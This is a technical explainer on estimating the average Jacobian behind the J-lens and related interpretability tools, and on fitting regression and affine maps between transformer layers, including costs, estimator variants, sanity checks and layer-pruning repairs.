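Differentiating a network takes only a few lines of code, because the software that trains neural networks already does it. The difficulties are the size of $J$, which has millions of entries, and a handful of small decisions that change what the matrix means. Most people start from the recipe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

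1. Take 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's pretraining data.
2. Run the model on one sequence and store the residual streams at every layer.
3. Pick one coordinate of the target state and backpropagate from that coordinate at all positions at once.
4. Average the resulting gradients over the source positions. This gives one row of the matrix for that prompt.
5. Repeat for the other coordinates, then average the finished matrices over the prompts.

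### Why backpropagation gives rows

Backpropagation computes the derivative of a single number with respect to everything that went into it. The target state $y$ has $d$ numbers, so we first combine them into one, $w^\top y$, using a chosen weight vector $w$. The backward pass then returns $w^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}$. In the two-entry example from the first section, the local Jacobian at $h = (1, 2)$ and $c = 3$ had the rows $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 1)$. Choosing $w = (1, 0)$ returns the first row, and $w = (0, 1)$ returns the second.

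A backward pass to an early layer goes through every later layer, so it also gives the same-numbered row of each later layer's Jacobian without extra passes.

Starting from all positions at once also saves work. Let $z_{t'}$ be the target state at position $t'$. Backpropagating from coordinate $i$ everywhere means differentiating the sum of $z_{t',i}$ over all $t'$, and at source position $t$ this gives

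$$\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial z_{t',i}}{\partial h_t}.$$

Positions before $t$ contribute nothing because they cannot depend on $h_t$. One pass therefore covers all 8,256 pairs of source and target positions in a 128-token sequence.

### A sum where the formula has an average

The published formula takes an expectation over target positions, but the paper's pseudocode sums over them. *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper, also sums over targets and then averages over sources. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) does the same for lenses fitted mainly to Mamba models, a recurrent alternative to transformers.

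If the expectation gives every pair of positions the same weight, the sum is larger than the expectation by a factor of $(S+1)/2$, where $S$ is the number of positions in use. Wang and Reid exclude the first 16 of 128 positions and the last one, so $S$ is 111 and the factor is 56. The lens gives the same ranking either way, because the final normalisation removes a common factor.

But one can also read the formula as picking $t$ first and then picking $t'$ from the positions from $t$ onward. Later source positions have fewer targets, so each of their pairs gets more weight. With 111 positions, pairs with $t' = t$ carry 1.8% of the weight under the first reading and 4.8% under the second, so the two matrices differ by more than a scale factor. Prompts of different lengths cause a further mismatch, because summing gives longer prompts larger matrices and so more influence on the mean.

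Outside the lens, the scale of $J$ matters. With the summed version, $\alpha J v$ predicts the total movement of all later states. Predicting the movement at one position requires a $J$ with a single-position target, and comparing $J$ with a regression matrix $W$ requires the same target for both. Otherwise a factor of 56 will look like a large disagreement between the two maps.

### Fewer backward passes

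For $d = 4{,}096$ and 1,000 prompts, the recipe needs about four million backward passes. Running several copies of a prompt in one batch, each with its own coordinate, reduces the number of passes but not the total arithmetic.

The whole matrix is often unnecessary. Setting $w$ to one token's row of the unembedding (times the gain of the final normalisation, where the model has one) gives that token's lens vector directly, in one pass per prompt. A monitor that watches for 50 words therefore needs 50 passes per prompt instead of thousands. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes the product of a local Jacobian with a given vector by differentiating twice. This takes a constant number of passes, but the fused attention routines that speed up models do not support second derivatives.

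For the whole matrix, random projections are the usual economy. Draw $u$ from a standard normal distribution and backpropagate from $u^\top y$. Since $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the identity,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u\,(u^\top J)\big] = J,$$

so multiplying each returned row by the column $u$ and averaging gives an unbiased estimate with any number of draws. *Q-WAM* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate $J^\top J$ in a robot-control model, with 12 backward passes per input instead of 448. *jspace-lenses* offers a lens for Llama 3.1 8B that used 32 random projections over 1,000 prompts, where the full recipe would need 4,096 passes for each prompt.

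The price is extra noise. *JLD* (2026), which estimates a matrix of squared sensitivities in vision models, splits the squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{V_{\text{content}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{probe}}}{nP}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $P$ is the number of random vectors for each input. Increasing $P$ reduces only the second part. If every prompt had the same Jacobian and received fresh random vectors, the relative error of $J$ itself would be about $\sqrt{(d+1)/(nP)}$, or 36% for the Llama numbers. The error would be larger for real prompts because their Jacobians differ.

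The 36% error is spread over all 4,096 output directions, so along the direction of any single token it is about 0.6% of the length of $Jh$. An error that small is unlikely to change the top token when it leads by a clear margin. Random projections therefore work well for finding the top tokens, but much less well for estimating singular values or the size of $W - J$.

### How many prompts, and at what cost

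Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With as few as 10 prompts, the J-lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and more prompts brought modest gains. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 prompts give a usable result. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts.

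These conclusions apply to readouts; the matrix itself converges more slowly, especially in early layers. On GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, the relative error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of prompts $n$, but it is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 therefore needs about 16 times as many prompts as layer 20 to reach the same accuracy.

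The local Jacobians of early layers have less in common, and this is probably the main reason. Wang and Reid computed them exactly for Mamba-2, at one random position in each of 200 texts. The average cosine similarity between two of these matrices was 0.033 at layer 0 and 0.537 at layer 56 of 64. If the matrices all have the same size and an average cosine of $c$, the mean of $n$ independent ones has a relative error of

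$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c\,n}}.$$

Reducing the error to 10% then requires about 2,900 independent positions at layer 0 and 86 at layer 56. These numbers come from same-position derivatives in a recurrent model, so they are only a rough guide for transformers.

The arithmetic comes to roughly $2NTdn$ operations, for a model with $N$ parameters and $n$ prompts of $T$ tokens. A backward pass costs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass here, less than in training, because nobody needs gradients for the weights. Measured times vary enormously with the size of the model:

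| Model | Hardware | Prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | One L4 GPU | 100 | 40 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Eight H200 GPUs | 4 | About an hour |
| Inkling | Sixteen H200 GPUs | 250 | 18.6 hours |

The Qwen figure comes from *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. The last row comes from *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a lens for a Thinking Machines model. The project handled 64 coordinates at a time, so it needed 96 backward passes per prompt. It split the prompts evenly between two machines and could combine their results exactly because $J$ is a mean.

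### Which derivative to average

Gurnee and colleagues tested five versions of the recipe on Sonnet 4.5, each with both a mean and a median. They scored each version on how often the lens recovered known intermediate concepts and how much the model's output changed when they removed a lens direction from the residual stream. The results were fairly consistent across versions, though the versions do not all estimate the same quantity.

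One choice is the layer at which the derivative ends. Stopping at the penultimate layer gave slightly better recovery than continuing to the last layer, and continuing sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the final block mostly calibrates the next-token prediction and holds less meaning. Wang and Reid go to the last layer, while *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for 24 training checkpoints, stops at the penultimate layer. Anyone comparing two published lenses should first check where each derivative ends.

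The derivative can also cover the same position only, later positions only, or both (the default). The same-position version is the most similar to the logit lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* interprets the published charts as showing that single-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens, and so attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to later positions. In its example, the model looks up basketball when it reads "Michael Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A derivative that includes later positions can detect this.

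Because $h$ also affects the attention weights, Gurnee and colleagues tried setting the gradients through queries and keys (the vectors that determine those weights) to zero. This could make the lens directions more causally effective, but the resulting derivative treats the attention weights as fixed, so it omits part of the response that $J$ is supposed to measure.

The median is meant to protect against a few enormous Jacobians. It made little difference on Sonnet 4.5, and it has drawbacks. An entry-by-entry median depends on the coordinate system, and medians computed on separate machines cannot be combined into the median over all the prompts. Multiplying the median matrix by $v$ also does not give the median response to $v$.

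How much removing outliers matters seems to depend on the model. On Sonnet 4.5, neither skipping the first several tokens nor restricting the type of text brought a meaningful improvement. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a large improvement from skipping positions on GPT-2 small. As the number skipped rose from 0 to 16 to 32, the typical rank of the model's own top token in early-layer readouts improved from 8,320 to 1,937 to 408, though the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The first few positions often hold unusually large vectors, which can skew a mean. Skipping these positions has almost no downside, so it seems the sensible default.

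*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* computes eight averages at each layer instead of one. It sorts the layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights that may be negative. The result is the average response $J$ only when each weight equals its cluster's share of the data.

### Keeping only the strongest pairs

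Yan and colleagues keep only the large Jacobians, which outlier removal would discard. For each pair of positions, they compute an energy, the squared size of the derivative of the target state with respect to the source state. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the energy, and they argue that the rest act as noise.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B with lenses fitted on 200 examples. Their recall score counts the combinations of layer and position in which a known intermediate concept appears among the lens's top ten tokens, averaged over six tasks.

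| Pairs in the average | Recall |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 |

The gain at 10–20% is substantial but uneven. With the top 20%, recall rose from 40.07 to 48.40 on multilingual prompts but fell slightly on multi-step questions, from 16.58 to 16.35. The score also rises when a lens shows the same concept in more places, even if it finds no additional concepts.

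Dropping the weak pairs noticeably changed the ranking, so together they must contribute to the sum. It is less clear whether their contribution is noise, since keeping only the top 1% of pairs did worse than using no filter.

The last two rows come from an attempt to separate next-token prediction from the reading of concepts. Yan and colleagues expected that removing same-position pairs would weaken only next-token prediction, but both got worse. On multi-step questions, however, recall held at 16.75 without the same-position pairs and fell to 13.28 with only those pairs, which fits the idea that such questions depend on information moving between positions.

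Filtering changes the quantity being estimated to an average over pairs chosen for their large derivatives, which overstates how strongly a typical context responds. Exact filtering also takes a lot of compute, because the usual backward pass sums over target positions before the energy of each pair can be measured.

### The R-lens and its altered backward pass

J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. A variant called the R-lens tries to fix this by changing only the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Three rules do the work:

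- When a layer normalises its input, the backward pass treats the divisor as a constant.
- Many MLPs use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The backward pass treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
- Where the MLP multiplies two branches together, each branch receives half of the gradient.

Attention keeps its ordinary gradient. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, the backward pass also freezes the routing weights.

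The R-lens output is no longer an average derivative, because the second rule replaces the slope of $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$, the function's value is 1.762 and its slope is 1.091, but the replacement is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. If $x$ rises by 0.1, the function rises by 0.109, which matches the slope, while the replacement gives 0.088. So the R-lens gets small changes wrong. But multiplying the replacement by the whole input gives $0.881 \times 2 = 1.762$, exactly the function's value, whereas multiplying the slope by the input gives 2.182.

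The R-lens therefore averages the derivatives of an altered model, in which certain factors are held at their current values and some gradients are halved. Neither the score identity nor the formula for $W - J$ applies to its matrix, and $\alpha$ times that matrix times $v$ does not predict the effect of a steering push to first order. But a lens multiplies its matrix by the whole state, not by a small change, so coefficients that reproduce whole values may suit it better. Golden's exact matrices for single inputs also come from altering derivatives in this way, but more thoroughly. The R-lens is not exact because it leaves attention unaltered and averages over contexts.

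In tests on several open models, the R-lens recovered intermediate concepts more often than the J-lens, except on the smallest model of each type, and its lead grew with model size. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 14. On nearly every model, removing the R-lens directions from the residual stream also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens directions did. Some of the noise in early J-lens readouts must come from the lens, since the concepts are already present in those layers.

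### The gain of the final normalisation

The output of $J$ is a change in the residual stream before the final normalisation. In many models, the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its *gain*. Suppose a perturbation changes two coordinates of the final state by 30 and 1, and their gains are $1/30$ and 1. The first coordinate seems to matter 30 times as much as the second in the output of $J$, but multiplying by the gains makes the two changes equal.

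This happens in Gemma 4 31B, where the gain shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. If one measures influence by the size of the change in the final residual stream, a few directions seem to account for nearly all of $J$'s influence, and the layers look more alike than they are. Steering the model along those directions does very little. The false pattern goes away if one analyses $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,J$, where $g$ is the vector of gains, or drops the eight most affected coordinates.

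Even then, the size of a change in the token scores can be misleading. In Gemma's early layers, the strongest direction mostly made small changes to the scores of a huge number of tokens that never occurred in the test corpus. Weighting each token's change by the probability the model assigns to that token avoids this problem.

The gain problem doesn't affect the lens readout, because the readout applies the normalisation after $J$. It can affect anything that measures the size of $J$ directly, including filters for outlier prompts and the energies that Yan and colleagues compute on the final states themselves.

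A related problem in GPT-2 medium is that the dominant directions of $J$ are about ten times as strong as the path that copies the residual stream unchanged, and they favour punctuation and grammatical words. At layer 12, replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ raised agreement with the model's next-token prediction to 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. However, a large $\lambda$ turns the J-lens into the logit lens, and a suitable value depends on whether $J$ sums or averages over target positions.

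### Checking the result

Errors in this computation are often hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts that all produced plausible numbers. One possible mistake is to record the vector entering a block instead of the one leaving it, which gives the neighbouring layer's Jacobian. That matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, so the difference could be mistaken for sampling noise.

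The quickest test replaces $J$ with the identity and needs no derivative. The lens should then give exactly the logit lens. A second test computes $J$ with the source layer equal to the target layer. Summing over target positions should then give exactly the identity, and averaging over pairs should give the identity times $2/(S+1)$, so this test also shows which of the two conventions the code follows. *JLence*, a reproduction of the J-lens on a Mac, runs both tests on four models.

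Neither test touches the layers in between. For those, one can push the state by a small amount $\varepsilon$ along a direction $v$, run the model both ways, and compare

$$\frac{F(h + \varepsilon v, c) - F(h - \varepsilon v, c)}{2\varepsilon}$$

with the local Jacobian times $v$. The step should be small, but not too small, because the computer then subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers and loses most of the digits. On Gemma 2 9B in 32-bit arithmetic, *JLence* found a discrepancy of 0.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. Smaller models tolerated a step of 0.01. In 64-bit arithmetic, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* got the discrepancy below one part in a million.

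Splitting the prompts into two halves and fitting a matrix to each gives a measure of sampling noise. Both matrices estimate the same true $J$, so their difference contains only their sampling errors, and the error of the combined matrix is about half the size of that difference. For Olmo 3 7B, matrices from two separate samples of 25 prompts agreed at 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match. This test can't detect a mistake that affects both halves, such as using the wrong layer.

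Cosines between Jacobians can also be misleadingly high, because all of them contain the same identity matrix from the residual stream. In the Olmo comparison, the cosine between the Jacobians of a randomly initialised model and the fully trained one was 0.509. After subtracting the identity from both, it was 0.008.

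## Fitting an affine map by regression

The regression map needs no backward passes. Running the model on a few hundred texts and solving one system of linear equations gives both the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$. Its weak point is that it can only measure slopes in directions where the activations in the data vary, and inside a transformer they vary millions of times more in some directions than in others. "Regression" also covers fits with different targets, which produce different matrices.

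### From activations to a matrix

The regression needs pairs of source state $h$ and target state $y$, recorded at chosen positions as the model runs on ordinary text. Yom Din and colleagues took one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Using every position yields more data for the same computation, but neighbouring positions come from the same passage, so each adds less information than a position from a new text would.

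Next, subtract the means and average two products over the $n$ recorded pairs:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum \tilde h\,\tilde h^\top, \qquad \hat C = \frac1n\sum \tilde y\,\tilde h^\top.$$

Both are $d \times d$ matrices that one can update text by text, so there is no need to store the states. Then solve

$$W_\lambda\,(\hat\Sigma + \lambda I) = \hat C, \qquad b = \bar y - W_\lambda\,\bar h.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ these are the normal equations. A positive $\lambda$ adds a *ridge penalty*, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$, to the mean squared error. The penalty pulls $W$ towards zero and makes the solution unique even when there are fewer tokens than dimensions.

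Yom Din and colleagues fit without centring or a constant, as do several of the pruning methods below, so the fitted line must pass through the origin. If $y = 10 + 2h$ and $h$ has mean 3 and variance 1, the best line through the origin has slope 5, not 2. When $h$ and $y$ are vectors, the omission adds a rank-one matrix to $W$, equal to the product of $b$ and a row vector. The predictions may be only slightly worse, because any nearly constant coordinate of the residual stream can serve as the missing constant, but the fitted matrix is no longer the $W$ of the earlier formulas.

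How the regression is solved also affects the result. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted affine maps to the MLPs of three small models. GPT-2's activations had a condition number (the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest) of about $3 \times 10^7$. Solving equations this badly conditioned can lose all of the roughly seven digits a 32-bit number carries, so 64-bit arithmetic is the safe choice. Gradient descent is a poor substitute for the direct solution. On one GPT-2 block, the exact solution explained 95% of the variance, but gradient descent had explained only 25% after 3,000 steps, which would have made a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear.

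The last step is a test on text that played no part in the fit. The usual score is the explained variance,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction. Suppose $y$ had nothing to do with $h$. A fit with 4,096 inputs and 8,192 independent tokens would still explain about half of the variance on those tokens. On new tokens its squared error would be about twice that of predicting the mean, an $R^2$ of about $-1$. With 100,000 tokens, the two scores would be about 0.04 and $-0.04$.

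The test text should come from other documents, or at least from separate stretches of text. When Whipp tested on five contiguous stretches in turn, the score's standard deviation averaged 0.024. A change of domain can have a larger effect. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps fitted on Wikipedia and on news sentences, GPT-2's top-token agreement fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other.

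### Directions in which activations barely vary

Suppose there are 10,000 independent samples, the noise in $y$ has variance 1, and $h$ has variance $v$ along a direction that is uncorrelated with the others. The estimated slope along that direction has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000\,v}$, and a ridge penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the slope by $v/(v+\lambda)$.

| | Variance 1 | Variance 0.0001 |
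|---|---|---|
| Standard error without a penalty | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of the slope kept with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 99% | 1% |

If the true slope is 1 in both directions, the unpenalised fit estimates the first slope almost exactly, but its estimate of the second is so noisy that it could be 0 or 2. The penalised fit estimates the second slope at about 0.01, which is 100 times too small, with a standard error small enough to make the estimate look precise.

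Dropping a slope of 1 along the weak direction barely affects prediction, because it adds only $1^2 \times 0.0001$ to a mean squared error that is already 1 from the noise. The unpenalised estimate adds the same amount on average, since its squared error of 1 in the slope is also multiplied by 0.0001. We therefore cannot use held-out $R^2$ to check whether the slope is right.

If the activations have a spread of only 0.01 units along some direction, regression estimates the slope there imprecisely. That slope still matters to someone who pushes the state one unit along the direction. Estimating $J$ does not require the activations to vary, because backpropagation measures the derivative at every token. The sampling error of $J$ depends on how much that derivative changes from context to context.

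A penalty can also shrink the weak directions towards the identity, which is a better target than zero because each layer adds an update to its input. To do this, one can regress the update $y - h$ on $h$ with a penalty on the fitted matrix $A$, then set $W = I + A$. Without a penalty, this gives the same map as regressing $y$ on $h$, as Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) note in *Ghosted Layers*. If the true slope along the weak direction is 1.2, penalising $W$ gives 0.012 and penalising $A$ gives 1.002.

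In *SHIFT-LLM*, Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two fits by replacing a quarter of the layers of Qwen2-1.5B with fitted affine maps. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 46.9% with the fit to the update and 37.0% with the direct fit to the state. Removing the layers without replacing them gave 45.8%, so the direct fit was worse than no repair. The penalty may be only part of the reason, because Bahri and colleagues also cut their corrections to rank 64 to save computation, and a direct fit cut in the same way would lose nearly all of the identity map.

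### Squared error on the later state

In 2023, Yom Din and colleagues compared their fitted matrices with passing the state on unchanged, in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. In GPT-2, they predicted the last layer's state from earlier layers and decoded the prediction into tokens. From early layers, the top decoded token matched the model's own in 28% to 45% of cases. The regression stayed more than 20 percentage points ahead of the unchanged state up to layer 44. In the first ten layers of BERT, the unchanged state almost never gave the right token.

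Yom Din and colleagues also replaced single components of a 24-layer GPT-2. Replacing attention with a linear map of the same position's input did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation. They speculate that the later layers need little further information from other positions, which would help explain why a map applied to each position separately works at all.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) fits a smaller version of the same map, with a rank of 1% of the width. At a width of 1,600, the rank is 16 and the matrix needs 51,200 parameters instead of 2.56 million. However, a rank-16 matrix cannot represent the identity, so it cannot reproduce most of what the residual stream copies forward.

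### Divergence between output distributions

The tuned lens has the same affine form and a different target. Write $p_x$ for the token probabilities that the final normalisation and the unembedding produce from a state $x$. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues choose the matrix $A$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_y \,\Vert\, p_{Ah+b}\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is the final state and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the lens's distribution is from the model's own. This problem has no closed-form solution. They start from the identity and take 250 steps of gradient descent with 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in all. Starting from the identity and stopping early has an effect much like the penalty on the update, because the gradient is weak along directions in which activations barely vary.

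In the 2023 tests, the logit lens's average token distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the average distributions of two Pythia models that differ 75-fold in size were 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens removed most of this bias and predicted better at every depth. Its maps also worked on neighbouring layers with little loss in performance, and maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it may miss intermediate concepts that don't affect the next token.

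How does this loss relate to squared error? Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, give an expansion that answers the question. If a prediction misses the true state by a small vector $\delta$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ weights each direction by how strongly the output probabilities change along it. To this order, the tuned lens minimises a squared error weighted by $F$.

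Weighting by the same invertible matrix $F$ for every token would not change the fit, because $F$ would cancel from both sides of the normal equations and leave the ordinary $W$. The tuned lens's matrix differs from $W$ because the weights vary from token to token and errors from early layers are not small. Where $F$ is zero, the loss does not determine the map. One therefore cannot read the tuned lens's matrix as an estimate of how the state changes between layers.

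### Replacing layers that have gone

Deleting layers or exiting early requires a substitute for a state that the model no longer computes. Regression is well suited to this because no other affine map, including one built on $J$, has a smaller mean squared error on the distribution of states used for the fit.

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, use a restricted form of it. In the last layer before the gap, let $a$ be the residual stream before the MLP adds its output $m$. They choose a matrix $T$ to minimise

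$$\lVert a + T m - y\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ is the state after the gap. The solution is an ordinary regression of $y - a$ on $m$. The matrix $T$ merges into the MLP's own second matrix, so the shortened model has no extra parameters. But $T$ acts only on the MLP's output and leaves $a$ unchanged, so it is not the $W$ of this subject either.

They removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, relative to the original model's, and perplexity on a word-completion test. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

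| Version | Accuracy (% of original) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 3.1 |
| Layers removed, no map | 82.5 | 2,217 |
| Map from least squares | 89.9 | 20.2 |
| Map from cosine distance | 90.9 | 15.9 |

Most of the damage visible in perplexity does not show up in multiple-choice accuracy. The cosine version of the fit, which requires gradient descent, minimises the angle between predicted and true updates and ignores their length. It probably does better than least squares because squared error gives most weight to the few tokens with very large vectors.

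The choice of text mattered more than the loss. With least squares, fitting on instruction data kept 89.6% of the original accuracy, while fitting on web text kept 80.5%. Raising the ridge penalty from 0 to 10,000 changed average accuracy only from 62.4% to 62.6%, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, where the weak directions hardly affect prediction.

Yun and colleagues regress the whole later state on the whole earlier one, without restricting the map to the MLP's output, and again leave out the constant. With 7 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B removed, average accuracy on nine tasks was 60.0% with their method, 59.7% with ReplaceMe and 42.6% with no repair, compared with 67.8% for the intact model. With 11 layers removed, their method's lead over ReplaceMe grew to 2.3 points.

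Bahri and colleagues also fit a constant, and treat each missing layer separately. Under one rule for choosing layers, which removes the deepest ones except the last, their maps raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 43.3% to 59.1%. Under the same rule, the maps worsened the perplexity of Vicuna-7B from 43.9 to 71.4. Bahri and colleagues suggest that some updates are too complex for an affine map. That would explain a small gain but not a loss, because, leaving aside the cut to rank 64, a least-squares correction cannot have a larger squared error on its calibration states than no correction. The harm must come from something this error does not measure, such as errors in sensitive directions or unfamiliar inputs to the remaining layers.

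Affine maps fitted between consecutive layers compose exactly into a single affine map. This composed map generally differs from one fitted directly across the whole gap, because the second regression's residuals may still correlate with the state two layers earlier, and only a direct fit can use that correlation.

Su and colleagues, who use ReplaceMe's least-squares repair with one map for each unbroken run of missing layers, show how much this matters. They grouped layers in twos and tested about 53,000 shortened versions of four models, with and without the repair. For Llama 3.1 8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed, the perplexities were:

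| How the layers were chosen | Repair | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best without repair | No | 84.2 |
| Best without repair | Yes | 44.1 |
| ReplaceMe's cosine rule | Yes | 94.0 |
| Best with repair | Yes | 35.1 |

The intact model has a perplexity of 13.7. Without repair, it is best to spread larger removals over two or three separate runs of layers, because two nearby gaps together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. With repair, it is best to remove one block, or one block and one other run, because a single map can account for the joint effect of adjacent layers.

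Checking every combination of layers takes too much compute for a large model, so Su and colleagues also remove layers one at a time, refitting the repair for every candidate. On Qwen3.8-27B with 16 of 64 layers removed, this gave a perplexity of 13.3, against 28.7 for the cosine rule and 10.1 for the intact model. But on Llama and Qwen3-14B, choosing layers by perplexity on Wikipedia text reduced scores to about chance on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. Removing a deep block instead kept accuracy at 67% and 68%.

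### What a high explained variance shows

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a linearity score of 0.99 between adjacent layers in GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. They centre the states at two layers, scale each set to total size 1, and compute

$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the scaled states. This is the $R^2$ of a linear regression, measured on the data that determine the fit.

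The residual connection accounts for much of that number. Suppose each coordinate of $h$ has variance 1 and the layer adds an unrelated update with variance 0.01. Predicting that $y$ equals $h$ then explains 99% of the variance of $y$, but none of the variance of the update. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that updates are small compared with the residual stream, and that the score drops considerably when it is computed for the update alone. The score also tends to fall during pretraining, so models do not acquire a high score by learning. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score, along with a version that excludes the residual part, to models that handle both images and text.

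The natural correction is to score the update, but those scores also need careful interpretation. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports an $R^2$ for whole blocks that rises from 0.17 in the first block of Mistral 7B to 0.93 in the last, and is about 0.95 at every depth in GPT-2. Whipp's held-out scores for GPT-2's MLPs range from 0.22 to 0.996, with most of the middle layers below 0.4. The two studies measure different components, which may explain some of the gap. Salfati's formula also divides by the total size of the update instead of its variance, so an update that was the same for every token would count as fully explained.

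A few high-variance coordinates can also dominate an $R^2$ pooled over all coordinates. If 99 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 10,000, a map that predicts the large one perfectly and the others not at all has an $R^2$ of 0.99. Similarly, Whipp's best GPT-2 block has an $R^2$ of 0.996, but the median over its 768 output coordinates is 0.16. Yom Din and colleagues report the average over coordinates, which is safer because each coordinate counts equally.

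In GPT-2's residual stream after block 3, 2 of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the states onto the strongest directions in blocks 3 to 8 and ran the rest of the model:

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. The severity depends on the model. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in the middle layers of such models one or two directions hold 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama 3 8B, the largest values are 30 to 40, and reaching that share of the variance takes hundreds of directions.

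Neither a high nor a low $R^2$ reliably predicts how much a model is damaged when an affine fit replaces part of it. Whipp replaced single MLPs with their affine fits and measured the change in perplexity. In the first block of a small Llama-style model, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, but perplexity rose by 76 from a starting value of about 41. In two blocks of TinyLlama, the fits had an $R^2$ below 0.1, but perplexity rose by at most 5.1. A fit should therefore be tested by putting it into the model and measuring the loss. Su and colleagues partly account for the effect on the loss without running this test, by weighting the fit's residual error by the gradient of the loss. Selecting by their score found a block within 5% of the best at 19 of 22 block lengths, compared with 2 of 22 for ReplaceMe's cosine distance.

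A good score for one map does not mean that several maps will work well together. The regression fits each map to states from the intact model, but every replacement changes the inputs of the next. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, $R^2$ fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151.

### A linear map without pairs

Quemy (2026), in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, also reports $R^2$ values for linear maps between layers, but the maps are not regressions. Optimal transport looks for the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another, where the cost is the squared distance and any point may go to any destination. For two normal distributions the answer is an affine map, with the matrix

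$$A = \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma'\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ are the covariances at the earlier and the later layer. The formula contains no covariance between the layers, so it does not use the information about which later state belongs to which earlier one.

In one dimension, the transport slope $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the regression slope is that ratio times the correlation. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.2, the transport slope is 1 and the regression slope is 0.2. The transport map then predicts with an $R^2$ of $-0.6$, and the regression with an $R^2$ of 0.04.

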